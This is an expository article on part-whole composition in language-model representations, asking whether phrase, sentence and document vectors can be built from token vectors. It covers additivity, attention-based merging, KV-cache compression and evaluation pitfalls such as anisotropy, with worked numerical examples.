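# Part-whole composition in language-model representations: can sentence, section and document vectors be built from token vectors?

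## What would it mean for a text's vector to be built from its parts?

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Most current models are transformers, neural networks that turn each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revise that vector layer by layer before predicting the next word. A ten-thousand-word document therefore becomes at least ten thousand vectors at every layer. Part-whole composition is the idea that one could compute a vector for a larger unit, such as a phrase, sentence, section or whole document, from the vectors of the smaller units inside it.

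In *Analyzing Transformer Dynamics as Movement through Embedding Space*, Singh (2023) proposes a strong version of this idea, that composition in a transformer is "additive and distributive". If so, it should be possible to replace the words of a context with one vector per segment (any contiguous stretch of text) without harming the model's predictions. This would allow shorter inputs and stored vectors for passages that come up often. It would also help interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a model's internal numbers represent, because they could describe a long context with a few segment-level concepts instead of thousands of token vectors. If composition fails, such a description may leave out information that the model's prediction depended on.

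Singh tried the replacement on 14 pretrained models, and none matched the score it got with the full text. This result is hard to interpret because the proposal combines several claims, any of which could be false. Separating them requires a little background on how a transformer works.

### One sentence through a transformer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the fragment "So long and thanks for" as an example. A language model first splits the fragment into tokens, the units it processes. In English a token is usually a whole word, so this fragment has five. Other languages tend to use more tokens per word, and a 12-word German sentence in the same textbook has 27. The model then looks up each token in a table that holds one vector for every item in its vocabulary, and also encodes the token's position. The vector from the table is the token's embedding.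 The embedding of "long" is the same in every text.

The vectors then go through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers (Jurafsky and Martin 2025, earlier draft chapter on transformers). Each layer has two main steps. Attention moves information between positions, and then a feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the vector already at that position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Its value at one position after a given layer is a hidden state.

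To predict the next token, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at "for", scores it against every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. In the textbook's example, the probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats.

Attention deserves a closer look, because it already contains an average. From the vector at each position, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying with three learned matrices. To update "for", it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including "for", and divides by the square root of the key's length. A function called softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output of one attention unit at position i, before a final matrix reshapes it,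 is

headᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ  (over all positions j ≤ i),

where vⱼ is the value at position j and αᵢⱼ its weight. So a transformer averages vectors at every layer as a matter of course. It doesn't follow that the whole network respects averages. The weights depend on the vectors themselves, the feedforward step typically sets negative numbers to zero partway through, and each layer also rescales its inputs. Put the average of two vectors in, and there is no general reason for the average of the two outputs to come out.

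The condition j ≤ i means that a hidden state in a left-to-right model depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states this property formally for models with this kind of attention. Adding more text leaves the keys and values of earlier tokens unchanged, so the software can store them in a KV cache and reuse them. The cache grows with every token, so a segment that took up one position instead of two hundred would shrink it.

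### A part read alone and a part read in context

A sentence has no single definite vector, because hidden states depend on the surrounding text. Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "wide". "It" refers to the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second, but its embedding is the same in both. Attention lets the hidden state at "it" draw on "chicken" and "road". In a left-to-right model, that state is still the same in both sentences because "tired" or "wide" comes later, though it might hold some information about each candidate.

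*Everyone Was Right* (2026) measures how much knowing which word a token is helps predict its hidden state at the deepest layer, using six small models from two families, with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Knowing the word removes between 19 and 38 percent of the squared error left by always guessing the overall mean. Part of speech or grammatical role adds a few points more, and context accounts for most of the rest. In both families the word's share falls as the models get larger, though six models of this size are weak evidence about the largest ones.

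Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token of a standard left-to-right transformer. "Almost surely" means that exceptions have probability zero when developers start from random parameters and train in the usual way. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. In principle, then, the final vector of a long document identifies the entire document, but this doesn't establish whether a simple method could put that information into a vector or get it out.

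A segment B has at least two vectors: f(B), which comes from running the model on B alone, and f(B | A), which comes from running it on A followed by B and then pooling only B's hidden states. (Pooling means turning several vectors into one, for example by averaging them or keeping the last.) Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024) show in *Late Chunking* how far the two can differ. They used an embedding model, a transformer trained to produce one vector per text, to measure the cosine similarity between the word "Berlin" and each of three sentences from the Wikipedia article on Berlin. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

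| Sentence | Read alone | Read in context |
|---|---|---|
| Names Berlin as Germany's capital and largest city | 0.8486 | 0.8495 |
| Begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants" | 0.7084 | 0.8249 |
| Begins "The city is also one of the states" | 0.7535 | 0.8498 |

Both columns use the same words, model and averaging rule. The result for the sentence that names the city hardly changes between them, but the results for the two sentences that refer back to it change a lot, because in context the vectors for "its" and "the city" include information from "Berlin". The in-context vector is not necessarily better, however. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) points out that the added context may also make segments of one document harder to tell apart.

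### Three claims that are easy to run together

Additivity is the claim that the vector of a whole is a weighted sum of the vectors of its parts:

f(AB) = w₁ f(A) + w₂ f(B).

Here AB is the joined text and w₁ and w₂ are ordinary numbers. Suppose f averages the hidden states of a text, and A and B have m and n tokens. If the part vectors are the in-context ones, additivity holds exactly for any model and any text, with weights m/(m+n) and n/(m+n), because the average over a document is always the length-weighted average of the averages over its pieces. Additivity is therefore a substantive claim about language models only when A and B go through the model separately.

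In a left-to-right model one can even write down the error. Nothing in B affects the hidden states of A, so A's contribution is the same either way, and the gap between f(AB) and the length-weighted sum of the isolated vectors is

n/(m+n) × [ f(B | A) − f(B) ].

With averaging and these weights, the error in additivity equals the change that A's presence causes in the average state of B, multiplied by B's share of the text. This error might be small if A and B are unrelated sentences, but it probably isn't small if B is full of pronouns.

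Distributivity is looser about the rule. It requires only that encoding the segments apart and then combining them give the same result as encoding the joined text:

f(AB) = g( f(A), f(B) ),

for some function g that doesn't depend on the particular text. Additivity with isolated vectors is the special case where g is a weighted sum. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, discuss a rule that is distributive without being additive in this sense. It multiplies the two vectors by two different fixed matrices M and N before adding them, Mx + Ny. A plain sum x + y gives the same result for a duck on a capybara as for a capybara on a duck, while the matrices generally keep the two scenes distinct.

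If g can be any function, distributivity holds almost trivially. Take f to be the hidden state at the last token. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, f(A) almost surely determines A, and f(B) determines B. A g that recovers both texts, joins them and runs the model again will therefore work. Nobody would call that composition, and Nikolaou and colleagues give no efficient way to recover a text from its final vector alone. Distributivity becomes interesting when g is much simpler than the model, such as a sum, a matrix or a small network, and works on texts that weren't used to fit it.

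Substitutability concerns predictions instead of vectors. It asks whether a model that receives pooled vectors in place of a text predicts what it would have predicted from the text:

p(next | text, prompt) ≈ p(next | pooled vectors, prompt).

*No Mean Feat* (Feldman and Artzi, 2025) defines an ideal context compressor in nearly the same way, and requires the match to hold for any prompt that might follow.

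To say how close two predictions are, researchers commonly use the KL divergence. If P is the distribution from the full text and Q the one from the pooled vectors, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with the sum running over all possible next tokens x. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Take "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too", and pretend that only "tired" and "wide" can follow. Say the full text gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the pooled vectors give 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139, about 0.23. Had the pooled vectors given 0.8 and 0.2, it would be about 0.04. In all of these cases "tired" stays the favourite, so a test that scores only the top choice would register no damage. The measure isn't symmetric, either: with P and Q swapped, the first figure becomes 0.31.

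### A vector can be predictable and still useless to the model

Singh argued that if composition is additive and distributive, it should be possible to replace a text's tokens with a pooled vector. This also requires all the vectors in a transformer's residual stream to belong to one common space, which Singh argued they do because the network keeps adding them together. The vectors do have the same width, so the first layer can accept a pooled vector without an error. But that layer was trained on token embeddings, and nothing in its training ensures that it will handle the average of forty last-layer states sensibly.

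A toy example with two-number vectors shows how additivity can hold exactly while the model still loses information it needs. Suppose f(A) is (2, 0), f(B) is (0, 2), and f(AB) is their average, (1, 1), so additivity holds with no error. Suppose also that the right prediction depends on a feedforward unit that outputs max(0, x₁ − 1.5), where x₁ is the first number in the vector. When A and B occupy separate positions, the unit outputs 0.5 at A, and attention can carry that value to the position where the model makes its prediction. When (1, 1) replaces them both, the unit outputs 0, because A's contribution to x₁ is still present but is now below the threshold of 1.5. Further training could lower the threshold to 0.5, and the unit would then output 0.5 for the pooled vector.

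Something like this may happen in real networks. Wattenberg and Viégas collect reports of a "predict/control discrepancy", in which the best vector for predicting a model's behaviour differs from the best vector for changing it. One explanation they offer, which they label speculative, is that attention leaves transformed copies of a feature at neighbouring positions. A researcher's detector could then pick up a copy that later layers barely use.

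The toy case also shows why it matters whether the model has been trained to use the pooled vector. There are three separate possible findings: a whole's vector is predictable from its parts, an unmodified model can use the pooled vector, and developers can train a model to use it. The third is the easiest to achieve and the least informative about how the original model works. Feldman and Artzi's definition allows the model that receives the compressed text to be adapted, and they do adapt it, training it to minimise the KL divergence from a version that has the full text.

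Their method also shows that substitutability doesn't require distributivity. Their pooling baseline averages adjacent hidden states, but the encoder first reads the entire document in both directions, so each average can already hold information from every other segment. If a model answers well from these vectors, that shows they can stand in for the text, but not that they could be computed from segments read separately.

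## Why might adding vectors preserve meaning, and where must it fail?

The idea that adding vectors combines meanings comes from models much simpler than transformers. One of them, Skip-gram, gives each word a single fixed vector, trained to predict the words that occur nearby. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) reported that the sum of two Skip-gram vectors was often close to the vector of a word or phrase that combined their meanings. The nearest vector to "Czech" + "currency" was "koruna", and the nearest to "Vietnam" + "capital" was "Hanoi". For "Russian" + "river", the nearest was "Moscow", with "Volga River" second.

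### Adding vectors multiplies predictions

Skip-gram's training objective explains why this works. The model has a vector vₐ for each word a that it predicts from, and a vector u꜀ for each neighbour c that it tries to predict. The probability of finding c near a is

p(c | a) = exp(u꜀ · vₐ) / Sₐ,

where Sₐ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives u꜀ · vₐ = log p(c | a) + log Sₐ. Write the same equation for a second word b and add the two:

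u꜀ · (vₐ + v_b) = log p(c | a) + log p(c | b) + a constant that doesn't depend on c.

Adding log probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so the summed vector gives a neighbouring word c a probability proportional to p(c | a) × p(c | b). Mikolov and colleagues compare this product to a logical AND, since c gets a high probability only if both a and b make it likely.

Suppose there are only three possible neighbours. "Russian" gives Moscow 0.7, Volga 0.25 and fishing 0.05, while "river" gives fishing 0.7, Volga 0.25 and Moscow 0.05. The products are 0.035 for Moscow, 0.0625 for Volga and 0.035 for fishing. Rescaled to sum to one, they become about 0.26, 0.47 and 0.26. Volga ranks second for each word separately but clearly first for the pair.

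The product isn't quite the right answer, though, because it counts the background frequency of c twice. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, avoid this by working with pointwise mutual information, or PMI. PMI(a, c) is the logarithm of p(c | a) / p(c), so it measures how much more likely c becomes when a is nearby. For two words, their result reduces to

log [ p(c | a, b) / p(c) ] = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + σ꜀ − τ.

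The last two terms are the error in simple addition. τ is the logarithm of p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)), which is zero if the two words occur independently. σ꜀ is the same quantity computed only over places where c is nearby. When both are zero, the sum is exact. Matching the sum to the vector of a single word, such as "king" for "royal" and "man", introduces a third error, the difference between the contexts of "king" and the contexts in which "royal" and "man" occur together. The equation follows from algebra, so the dispute is over how large the terms are. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) challenges the claim that the third error is small in the cases where word arithmetic succeeds.

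Skip-gram vectors match PMI only approximately. Naito, Yokoi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Additive Compositionality*, made the match closer by subtracting the frequency-weighted average of all word vectors, which raised the accuracy of addition 3.5-fold on one of their measures.

### Independent words call for a sum, inseparable words for an average

*The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (Tian, Okazaki and Inui, 2015) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that composition is more accurate the more exclusively two words occur together, and such words are strongly dependent, not independent.

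Their method starts with a vector computed from the contexts of a whole phrase, such as "tax rate", in an imaginary corpus large enough to contain the phrase many times. They then ask how far this vector is from the average of the vectors for "tax" and "rate". Let r₁ be the share of occurrences of "tax" with no "rate" beside them, and r₂ the share of occurrences of "rate" with no "tax" beside them. The contexts of "tax" are a mixture of those two situations, and Tian and colleagues show that in a large enough corpus the vectors mix in the same proportions:

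w(tax) ≈ r₁ w(tax elsewhere) + (1 − r₁) w(tax rate),

and likewise for "rate". Subtracting the average of the two word vectors from the phrase vector leaves

½ [ (r₁ + r₂) w(tax rate) − r₁ w(tax elsewhere) − r₂ w(rate elsewhere) ].

To find the length of this difference, they square it. They prove that, under their assumptions, all three vectors have length close to 1. They assume that the two "elsewhere" vectors are unrelated, so the product of those two averages out to zero. They also assume that each "elsewhere" vector is, if anything, positively related to the phrase vector. Those products enter with a minus sign, so dropping them can only make the estimate larger. The result is

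distance ≤ √( ½ (r₁² + r₂² + r₁r₂) ).

If each word appears without the other a tenth of the time, the distance is at most 0.12. The limit rises to 0.61 at half the time and 1.10 at nine tenths. A vector of zeros is at distance 1 from every phrase vector, so when r₁ and r₂ are equal and above about 0.82, the guarantee is weaker than the one a vector of zeros provides. Most ordinary phrases are probably in that range. For example, "tax" and "rate" each usually appear without the other. Tian and colleagues argue that their result also supports averaging for rare and unseen phrases, but in those cases any accuracy has to come from the positive relation that the derivation discards.

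The proof also requires the vectors to encode probabilities with a function that is steep near zero and flat for large values, such as the logarithm. Using raw probabilities doesn't meet this condition.

The two results are compatible because Allen and Hospedales add vectors, while Tian and colleagues average them. "Burkina" and "Faso" hardly ever occur apart, so the vectors for "Burkina", "Faso" and "Burkina Faso" are nearly the same. The average of the two word vectors is therefore right, and their sum is twice as long as it should be. If two words are independent, each contributes something new, so the sum is right and the average is half as long as it should be.

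Cosine similarity can't detect this error because the sum and the average point in the same direction, but their length still matters for meaning. Naito and colleagues show that a frequency-weighted average of word vectors approximates OR, as when "case" means either "box" or "instance". For two equally common words, the vectors for AND (the sum) and OR (the average) therefore differ only in length, by a factor of two.

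### Adding evidence across sentences

Sentences raise the same issue as a question about evidence. Suppose a text has some hidden property z, such as whether it is about finance or rivers, and two segments A and B each give a clue. If A and B are independent once z is known, then

P(z | A, B) = P(z) P(A | z) P(B | z) / P(A, B).

By Bayes' rule, P(A | z) = P(z | A) P(A) / P(z), and the same holds for B. Substituting both and taking logarithms gives

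log P(z | A, B) = log P(z | A) + log P(z | B) − log P(z) + constant,

where the constant is the same for every value of z. This is a simple rule for combining segments: add the log-probabilities and subtract the prior once, because both segments' estimates already include it.

The rule is easier to follow in odds. Suppose finance and rivers start out equally likely, or 1:1. Sentence A alone makes finance three times as likely as rivers, and sentence B alone makes it four times as likely. The rule multiplies these to give odds of 12:1. If B is instead a copy of A, the odds should stay at 3:1, but the rule gives 9:1 because it counts the same evidence twice.

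Averaging the log-odds has the opposite problem. For the 3:1 and 4:1 sentences it gives √12:1, or about 3.5:1, which is less confident than B alone. Ten independent sentences at 3:1 should give 59,049:1, but averaging still gives 3:1. Averaging is correct only if every segment repeats the same evidence. Sentences in real documents share a topic and partly repeat one another, so neither adding nor averaging can be right for all documents.

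When the prior is uneven, it must be counted only once. Suppose the prior odds of finance are 1:9, and the two sentences multiply those odds by 3 and 4. Read separately, the sentences give odds of 3:9 and 4:9, and the correct combined odds are 12:9, slightly in favour of finance. Multiplying the two separate odds counts the prior twice and gives 12:81, strongly against finance.

### Do hidden states contain log-probabilities of concepts?

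This derivation would apply directly to language models if their vectors were made of log-probabilities. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, prove a result of this kind. They model text as the product of hidden discrete concepts z₁, z₂ and so on, such as tense, topic or sentiment. Under certain conditions, the vector f(x) from which a language model predicts the next token after context x is approximately

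f(x) ≈ M ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists log P(zᵢ | x) for every value of every concept, M is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. Combining this with the evidence rule suggests

f(AB) ≈ f(A) + f(B) − f₀,

with f₀ the vector that corresponds to the prior, and with a possible leftover shift in one fixed direction. Liu and colleagues don't draw this conclusion themselves, and it depends on a good deal.

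Their theorem assumes that the context and the next token are related only through the concepts, and that the model has learned to predict ideally. Beyond that it has three conditions:

- The output vectors of different tokens must vary enough to span the whole space.
- The context must leave almost no uncertainty about the concepts.
- Changing the next token must change the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

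The second condition is awkward for composition. A sentence that leaves the odds at 3:1 has an uncertainty of 0.81 bits, which is far from zero, given that the maximum for a two-way choice is 1 bit. So the theorem applies least well to short, ambiguous segments, which are where combining evidence would help most.

The theorem's list treats each concept separately, so the evidence rule also needs sentences to be independent given each concept on its own. Suppose the concept is sentiment and the sentences are "What a wonderful film" and "I'm being sarcastic". The first alone might put the odds of a positive review at 9:1, and the second alone might leave them at 1:1. The rule combines these into 9:1 in favour of a positive review, but the two sentences together imply a negative one. The rule fails here because the sentences aren't independent given sentiment alone, though they may well be independent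 given both sentiment and sarcasm.

The experiments moderately support the theorem. Liu and colleagues trained a method to extract concept log-probabilities from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and compared the results with estimates from supervised linear classifiers on 27 concepts. The correlations between the two were about 0.70 to 0.80 for their best variant, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in hidden states. They didn't test whether the vectors of two segments add up to the vector of the joined text.

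Behavioural evidence comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers in keeping with some persona, such as a narcissist. At the same time they steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its hidden states. They then measured how likely the model was to answer a new question in the same persona. A short formula predicted the log-odds:

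log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

Here m is the strength of steering, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out results. This supports addition, because a vector added to the hidden state contributes a roughly constant amount of log-odds if the steering isn't too strong. But the effects of the examples don't simply add up. If α were 0.5, four times as many examples would give only twice the log-odds. A pooled vector that summed equal contributions from N examples would therefore overshoot the full text's effect on the model.

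### The same prediction can rest on different amounts of evidence

Averaging also loses the number of items averaged, though a model's next prediction may not reveal this. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with coin tosses. Someone who starts with no preference among possible coins and has seen k heads in n tosses should predict heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). This probability is 0.5 after one head in two tosses and also after twenty in forty. One more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 but the second only to 0.51. The proportion of heads was the same in both cases, so an average alone can't determine how much the estimate should change.

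Li and colleagues gave nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a coin followed by new tosses, and measured how far the models' predictions moved. From this they calculated how many new tosses the earlier evidence was equivalent to. For 64 earlier tosses, the correct figure is 64. The models' figures ranged from 20 to 53 when they read the tosses as a sequence, and from 9 to 151 when they read a summary of the counts. So models handle the amount of evidence badly even when it is in the text.

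A vector did worse in an experiment by Li and colleagues. They took the average difference between hidden states for coin-toss sequences with 75 and 25 percent heads, and added it to a model's hidden states. The model then made the same prediction as it would have made after a real sequence. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses then removed the effect, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. The experiment shows how a substitution could pass a test on the next token and fail a few sentences later, although it didn't test pooled text. Feldman and Artzi's requirement that the match hold for any following prompt would catch such a failure.

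### Attention combines segments exactly, but only for one query

Inside a transformer there is one place where combining segments works without any error. Take a single attention unit with a query q and fixed keys and values, and leave the division by the square root of the key's length inside the keys. For segment A, define

Z_A = Σ exp(q · kⱼ) and o_A = (1/Z_A) Σ exp(q · kⱼ) vⱼ,

with both sums over the tokens of A. Z_A is the total weight of the segment before normalisation, and o_A is what attention would output if A were the whole text. Define Z_B and o_B in the same way. Attention over both segments divides the sum of all the weighted values by the sum of all the weights. The weighted values of A sum to Z_A o_A, and those of B to Z_B o_B, so the output is

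o = (Z_A o_A + Z_B o_B) / (Z_A + Z_B).

*Hydragen* (2024) proves this identity. *FlashInfer* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds it into software that runs language models. The software stores each block's output with the logarithm of its Z and can merge the blocks in any order. The pair (o, Z) contains an average and its total weight, and the coin example lacked that weight.

The catch is that both o_A and Z_A depend on the query. *Context Memorization for Efficient Long Context Generation* (2026) accordingly limits merging to results for the same query. To see how much this matters, suppose A has two tokens with keys (2, 0) and (0, 0) and values 10 and 2. B has two tokens with keys (0, 2) and (0, 0) and values 0 and 4. Two different queries give:

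| | Query (1, 0) | Query (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Z_A | 8.39 | 2.00 |
| o_A | 9.05 | 6.00 |
| Z_B | 2.00 | 8.39 |
| o_B | 2.00 | 0.48 |
| A's share of the weight | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Combined output | 7.69 | 1.54 |

A's share falls from 81 to 19 percent even though the text hasn't changed, and A's own output changes too. No single vector with a fixed weight can represent A under both queries.

Replacing A's two tokens with one that has their average key, (1, 0), and their average value, 6, lowers A's weight under the first query from 8.39 to exp(1), or 2.72. A's share of the attention drops from 0.81 to 0.58, and the output drops from 7.69 to 4.30. *KeepKV* (2025) calls this loss of weight "attention sag" and proves that it happens under any weighted average of the keys. According to *SelKV* (2026), merging m tokens into one reduces their weight by roughly a factor of m. This loss is severe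 for long segments. If all tokens have equal scores, a 200-token segment next to 200 other tokens gets half the attention before merging and 1/201 afterward.

One remedy is to add log m to the merged token's score, which multiplies its weight by m. *SemantiCache* (2026) does this with averaged keys and values. In the example, the correction raises A's share to 0.73, still short of 0.81, and brings the output to 4.92. Under the second query the correction is exact, because A's two tokens have the same score. The exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials, so the corrected weight is too small whenever the scores within a segment differ. The error is largest when one token scores much higher than the rest, as in a long paragraph that contains the one name relevant to the query.

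The argument so far takes the keys and values as given. That is reasonable in the first layer, where they come from token embeddings and positions. After that layer, B's hidden states contain information from A, so B's second-layer keys differ from those it would have alone. Suppose reading A first moves B's first key from (0, 2) to (1, 2). Under the query (1, 0), Z_B rises from 2.00 to 3.72 and A's share falls from 0.81 to 0.69. The identity still holds for the new keys, but processing B separately gives the old ones. This mismatch is the central difficulty for systems that cache passages separately.

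### Order and roles

Even a perfect sum cannot record who did what to whom, as in the example of the duck and the capybara. Wattenberg and Viégas trace this objection to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks are inherently limited in their ability to express such relations. Most replies since then propose ways to bind a vector to its role.

Of the ways to keep roles apart, binding with matrices, Mx + Ny, is the closest to addition. If M and N are random rotations, M·duck and N·duck are almost at right angles, so a later layer can check for a duck on top by taking the dot product with M·duck. Applying the matrices repeatedly can encode a tree, because M followed by N generally differs from N followed by M. However, each feature now needs a separate direction for every role, and errors grow as more of these directions share the same space. Wattenberg and Viégas point out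 that attention layers do something similar, since they multiply a vector by a matrix before adding it at another position. The resemblance is loose, because nothing forces those matrices to keep roles apart.

A second approach multiplies the vectors into a table, the outer product xyᵀ. If duck is (1, 0) and capybara is (0, 1), the table for a duck on a capybara has its single 1 in the top right corner, and the table for a capybara on a duck has it in the bottom left. Multiplying the table by y gives back x, up to a scale factor. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers produce a table of almost 17 million, so practical versions compress it, which introduces some error. According to Wattenberg and Viégas, the evidence that real networks use this method is mixed.

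The remaining option is to use references between tokens. A token's vector might include a pointer to another position, or two tokens might carry a matching label that marks them as belonging together. Wattenberg and Viégas cite studies that found signs of both in transformers. This is a good answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, but it doesn't help someone who wants to pool the tokens. Suppose "duck" and "above" carry a label p, while "capybara" and "below" carry a label q. Their sum is

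duck + above + capybara + below + 2p + 2q.

Swap the animals and the sum is identical. The labels worked only while the tokens had separate vectors.

So the objection is decisive for sums of plain token embeddings, but less so for sums of hidden states. By a middle layer, attention may have added something like "is on top" to the vector at "duck", in a form that survives addition, though this needs to be tested by experiment. Tian and colleagues found a similar fix for word vectors. They label context words by their position relative to the target, so that a word has one vector as the left half of a phrase and another as the right half. Averaging then preserves order because each vector already encodes which half its word was in.

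### Negation and idiom

Addition also fails for negation, but for a different reason. Suppose adding a fixed vector n for "not" turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot". Adding n twice to the vector for "hot" would then leave it unchanged, so n would have to be zero, and "hot" and "cold" would have the same vector.

Naito and colleagues show how to negate individual words. The vectors for "love" and "hate" are quite similar, with a cosine of about 0.5, because both words appear in discussions of emotion. Negating a word therefore requires choosing a category and subtracting its frequency-weighted average vector from each word in it. The weighted average of the resulting vectors is zero, so if a word makes up a share s of the category's occurrences, the average of all the others must be −s/(1 − s) times that word's vector. NOT therefore reverses a word's direction within its category.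 The result depends on the category chosen, since the opposite of "mother" is "father" among parents but "daughter" in the relation between parent and child. This operation is a subtraction followed by a multiplication, and it applies to single words. Naito and colleagues don't show that adding the word vectors in "the film was not good" produces this kind of negation.

Adding word vectors fails for idioms and names because their meanings can't be predicted from their parts. Mikolov and colleagues give "Air Canada" and "Boston Globe" as examples. For "Air Canada", the error that Allen and Hospedales call σ꜀ is large because "flight" and "passengers" are far more common near the phrase than the separate associations of "air" and "Canada" would suggest. Mikolov and colleagues searched for pairs of words that occur together unusually often, replaced each pair with a single token, and trained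 a vector for it from scratch instead of composing one.

That solution needs many examples of every phrase, and most phrases are rare. Tian and colleagues count about 16,000 words that occur more than 200 times in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. Those words could form 256 million ordered pairs, but only about 46,000 two-word phrases occur that often.

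## Can the vector of a word or phrase be predicted from its pieces?

A transformer produces a vector for any phrase, whereas skip-gram has none for a phrase that rarely occurs in its training data. Researchers can therefore run a transformer on a phrase and on each of its parts, and measure how well a simple rule predicts the phrase's vector from those of its parts. These experiments do not show what would happen if the predicted vector replaced the phrase inside a running model.

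### Predicting a phrase from its two halves

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, made this comparison for 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotations. The annotations split each phrase in two, so "green eggs and ham" becomes "green eggs" and "and ham". The models were BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which are all small and now old. Liu and Neubig took vectors from the last layer, using either the average of all hidden states or the hidden state at a single token. For GPT-2 that was the last token, and for the other three it was CLS, a special token at the start of every text.

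They tried six rules: the sum of the two halves, the left half alone, the right half alone, a weighted sum, a small neural network, and an affine rule, which is a weighted sum plus a constant vector b:

f(AB) ≈ w₁ f(A) + w₂ f(B) + b.

The weights are single numbers and, like b, are the same for every phrase. Liu and Neubig fitted them on 90 percent of the phrases and tested them on held-out phrases. The affine rule usually gave the highest cosine similarity to the model's own vector, reaching 0.91 for BERT's averages and 0.9997 for DeBERTa's CLS token.

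Both figures are less impressive than they look. With BERT's averages, the right half alone scores 0.89, so the left half adds very little. One likely reason is that the splitting procedure tends to leave most of a long phrase on the right, so the phrase's average is mostly the average of its right half. For example, it separates "of" from "two perilous days spent among the planters". This would also explain why longer phrases were easier to predict from averages, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 between length and score in the three models for which Liu and Neubig report them.

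### Why a cosine of 0.9997 can mean almost nothing

The problem with the DeBERTa figure is that unrelated phrases also have very similar vectors. In many models the vectors of all texts share a large common component, a property researchers call anisotropy. Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length 10 and an individual part of length 1, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Two unrelated phrases then have a cosine of 100/101, or 0.990.

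Adding vectors raises the cosine further, because their shared parts line up and their individual parts don't. The sum of two word vectors has a cosine of 0.993 with an unrelated phrase. If the sum's individual part pointed in exactly the same direction as the phrase's, the cosine would be 0.9996. The cosines for a useless prediction and an excellent one therefore differ by less than 0.01.

Liu and Neubig corrected for this by comparing each prediction with a random phrase as well as the right one. They divided the prediction's distance from the right phrase by its distance from the random phrase, where distance is one minus the cosine. This error ratio is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for one equally far from both phrases.

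| Rule | BERT average: cosine | BERT average: error ratio | DeBERTa CLS: cosine | DeBERTa CLS: error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.9991 | 0.76 |
| Left half only | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.9976 | 0.47 |
| Right half only | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.9991 | 0.71 |
| Affine | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.9997 | 0.94 |

For DeBERTa's CLS token, the affine rule has the highest cosine of all six rules but the worst error ratio, probably because its constant b can supply the shared component by itself, which brings the prediction close to every phrase. The left half alone has the lowest cosine and the best error ratio.

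The right baseline also depends on the layer. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026) reports that in all-mpnet-base-v2, a model that turns a sentence into one vector, the cosine between random texts averaged 0.45 to 0.50 in layers 5 to 11 but only about 0.15 in the last layer, layer 12. A cosine of 0.5 between a prediction and its target would therefore be little or no better than chance in layer 8, but well above chance in layer 12.

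Two other corrections follow from the toy example. The first is to subtract the average vector before computing cosines, which in the example would give 0 for the useless prediction and 1 for the excellent one. The second is to check whether the right phrase is the nearest among many candidates, since the shared component raises every candidate's score about equally. With either correction, random phrases are an easy comparison, because a prediction that records only some of the words will still be closer to the right phrase than to a random one. The prediction for "green eggs and ham" should therefore also be closer to the vector of that phrase than to the vector of "red eggs and ham".

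### Predictable vectors without predictable meanings

If a composition rule captures how meanings combine, it should work well for "population growth" and badly for "gravy train". Liu and Neubig asked three people to rate about 1,000 phrases from 1 (the meaning doesn't follow from the parts) to 3 (it follows completely). The phrases included idioms, such as "sail under false colors", and ordinary phrases with the same grammar and similar frequency, such as "distribute among poor parishioners".

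The ratings were almost unrelated to how well the rule predicted each phrase. Across the eight combinations of model and vector type, the rank correlations ran from −0.05 to 0.19. Liu and Neubig also looked at phrases in which people thought one half contributed more to the meaning. The phrase's vector was closer to that half only 44 to 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. For example, people thought "noble gas" was mainly about gas, but RoBERTa's vector for it was closer to "noble".

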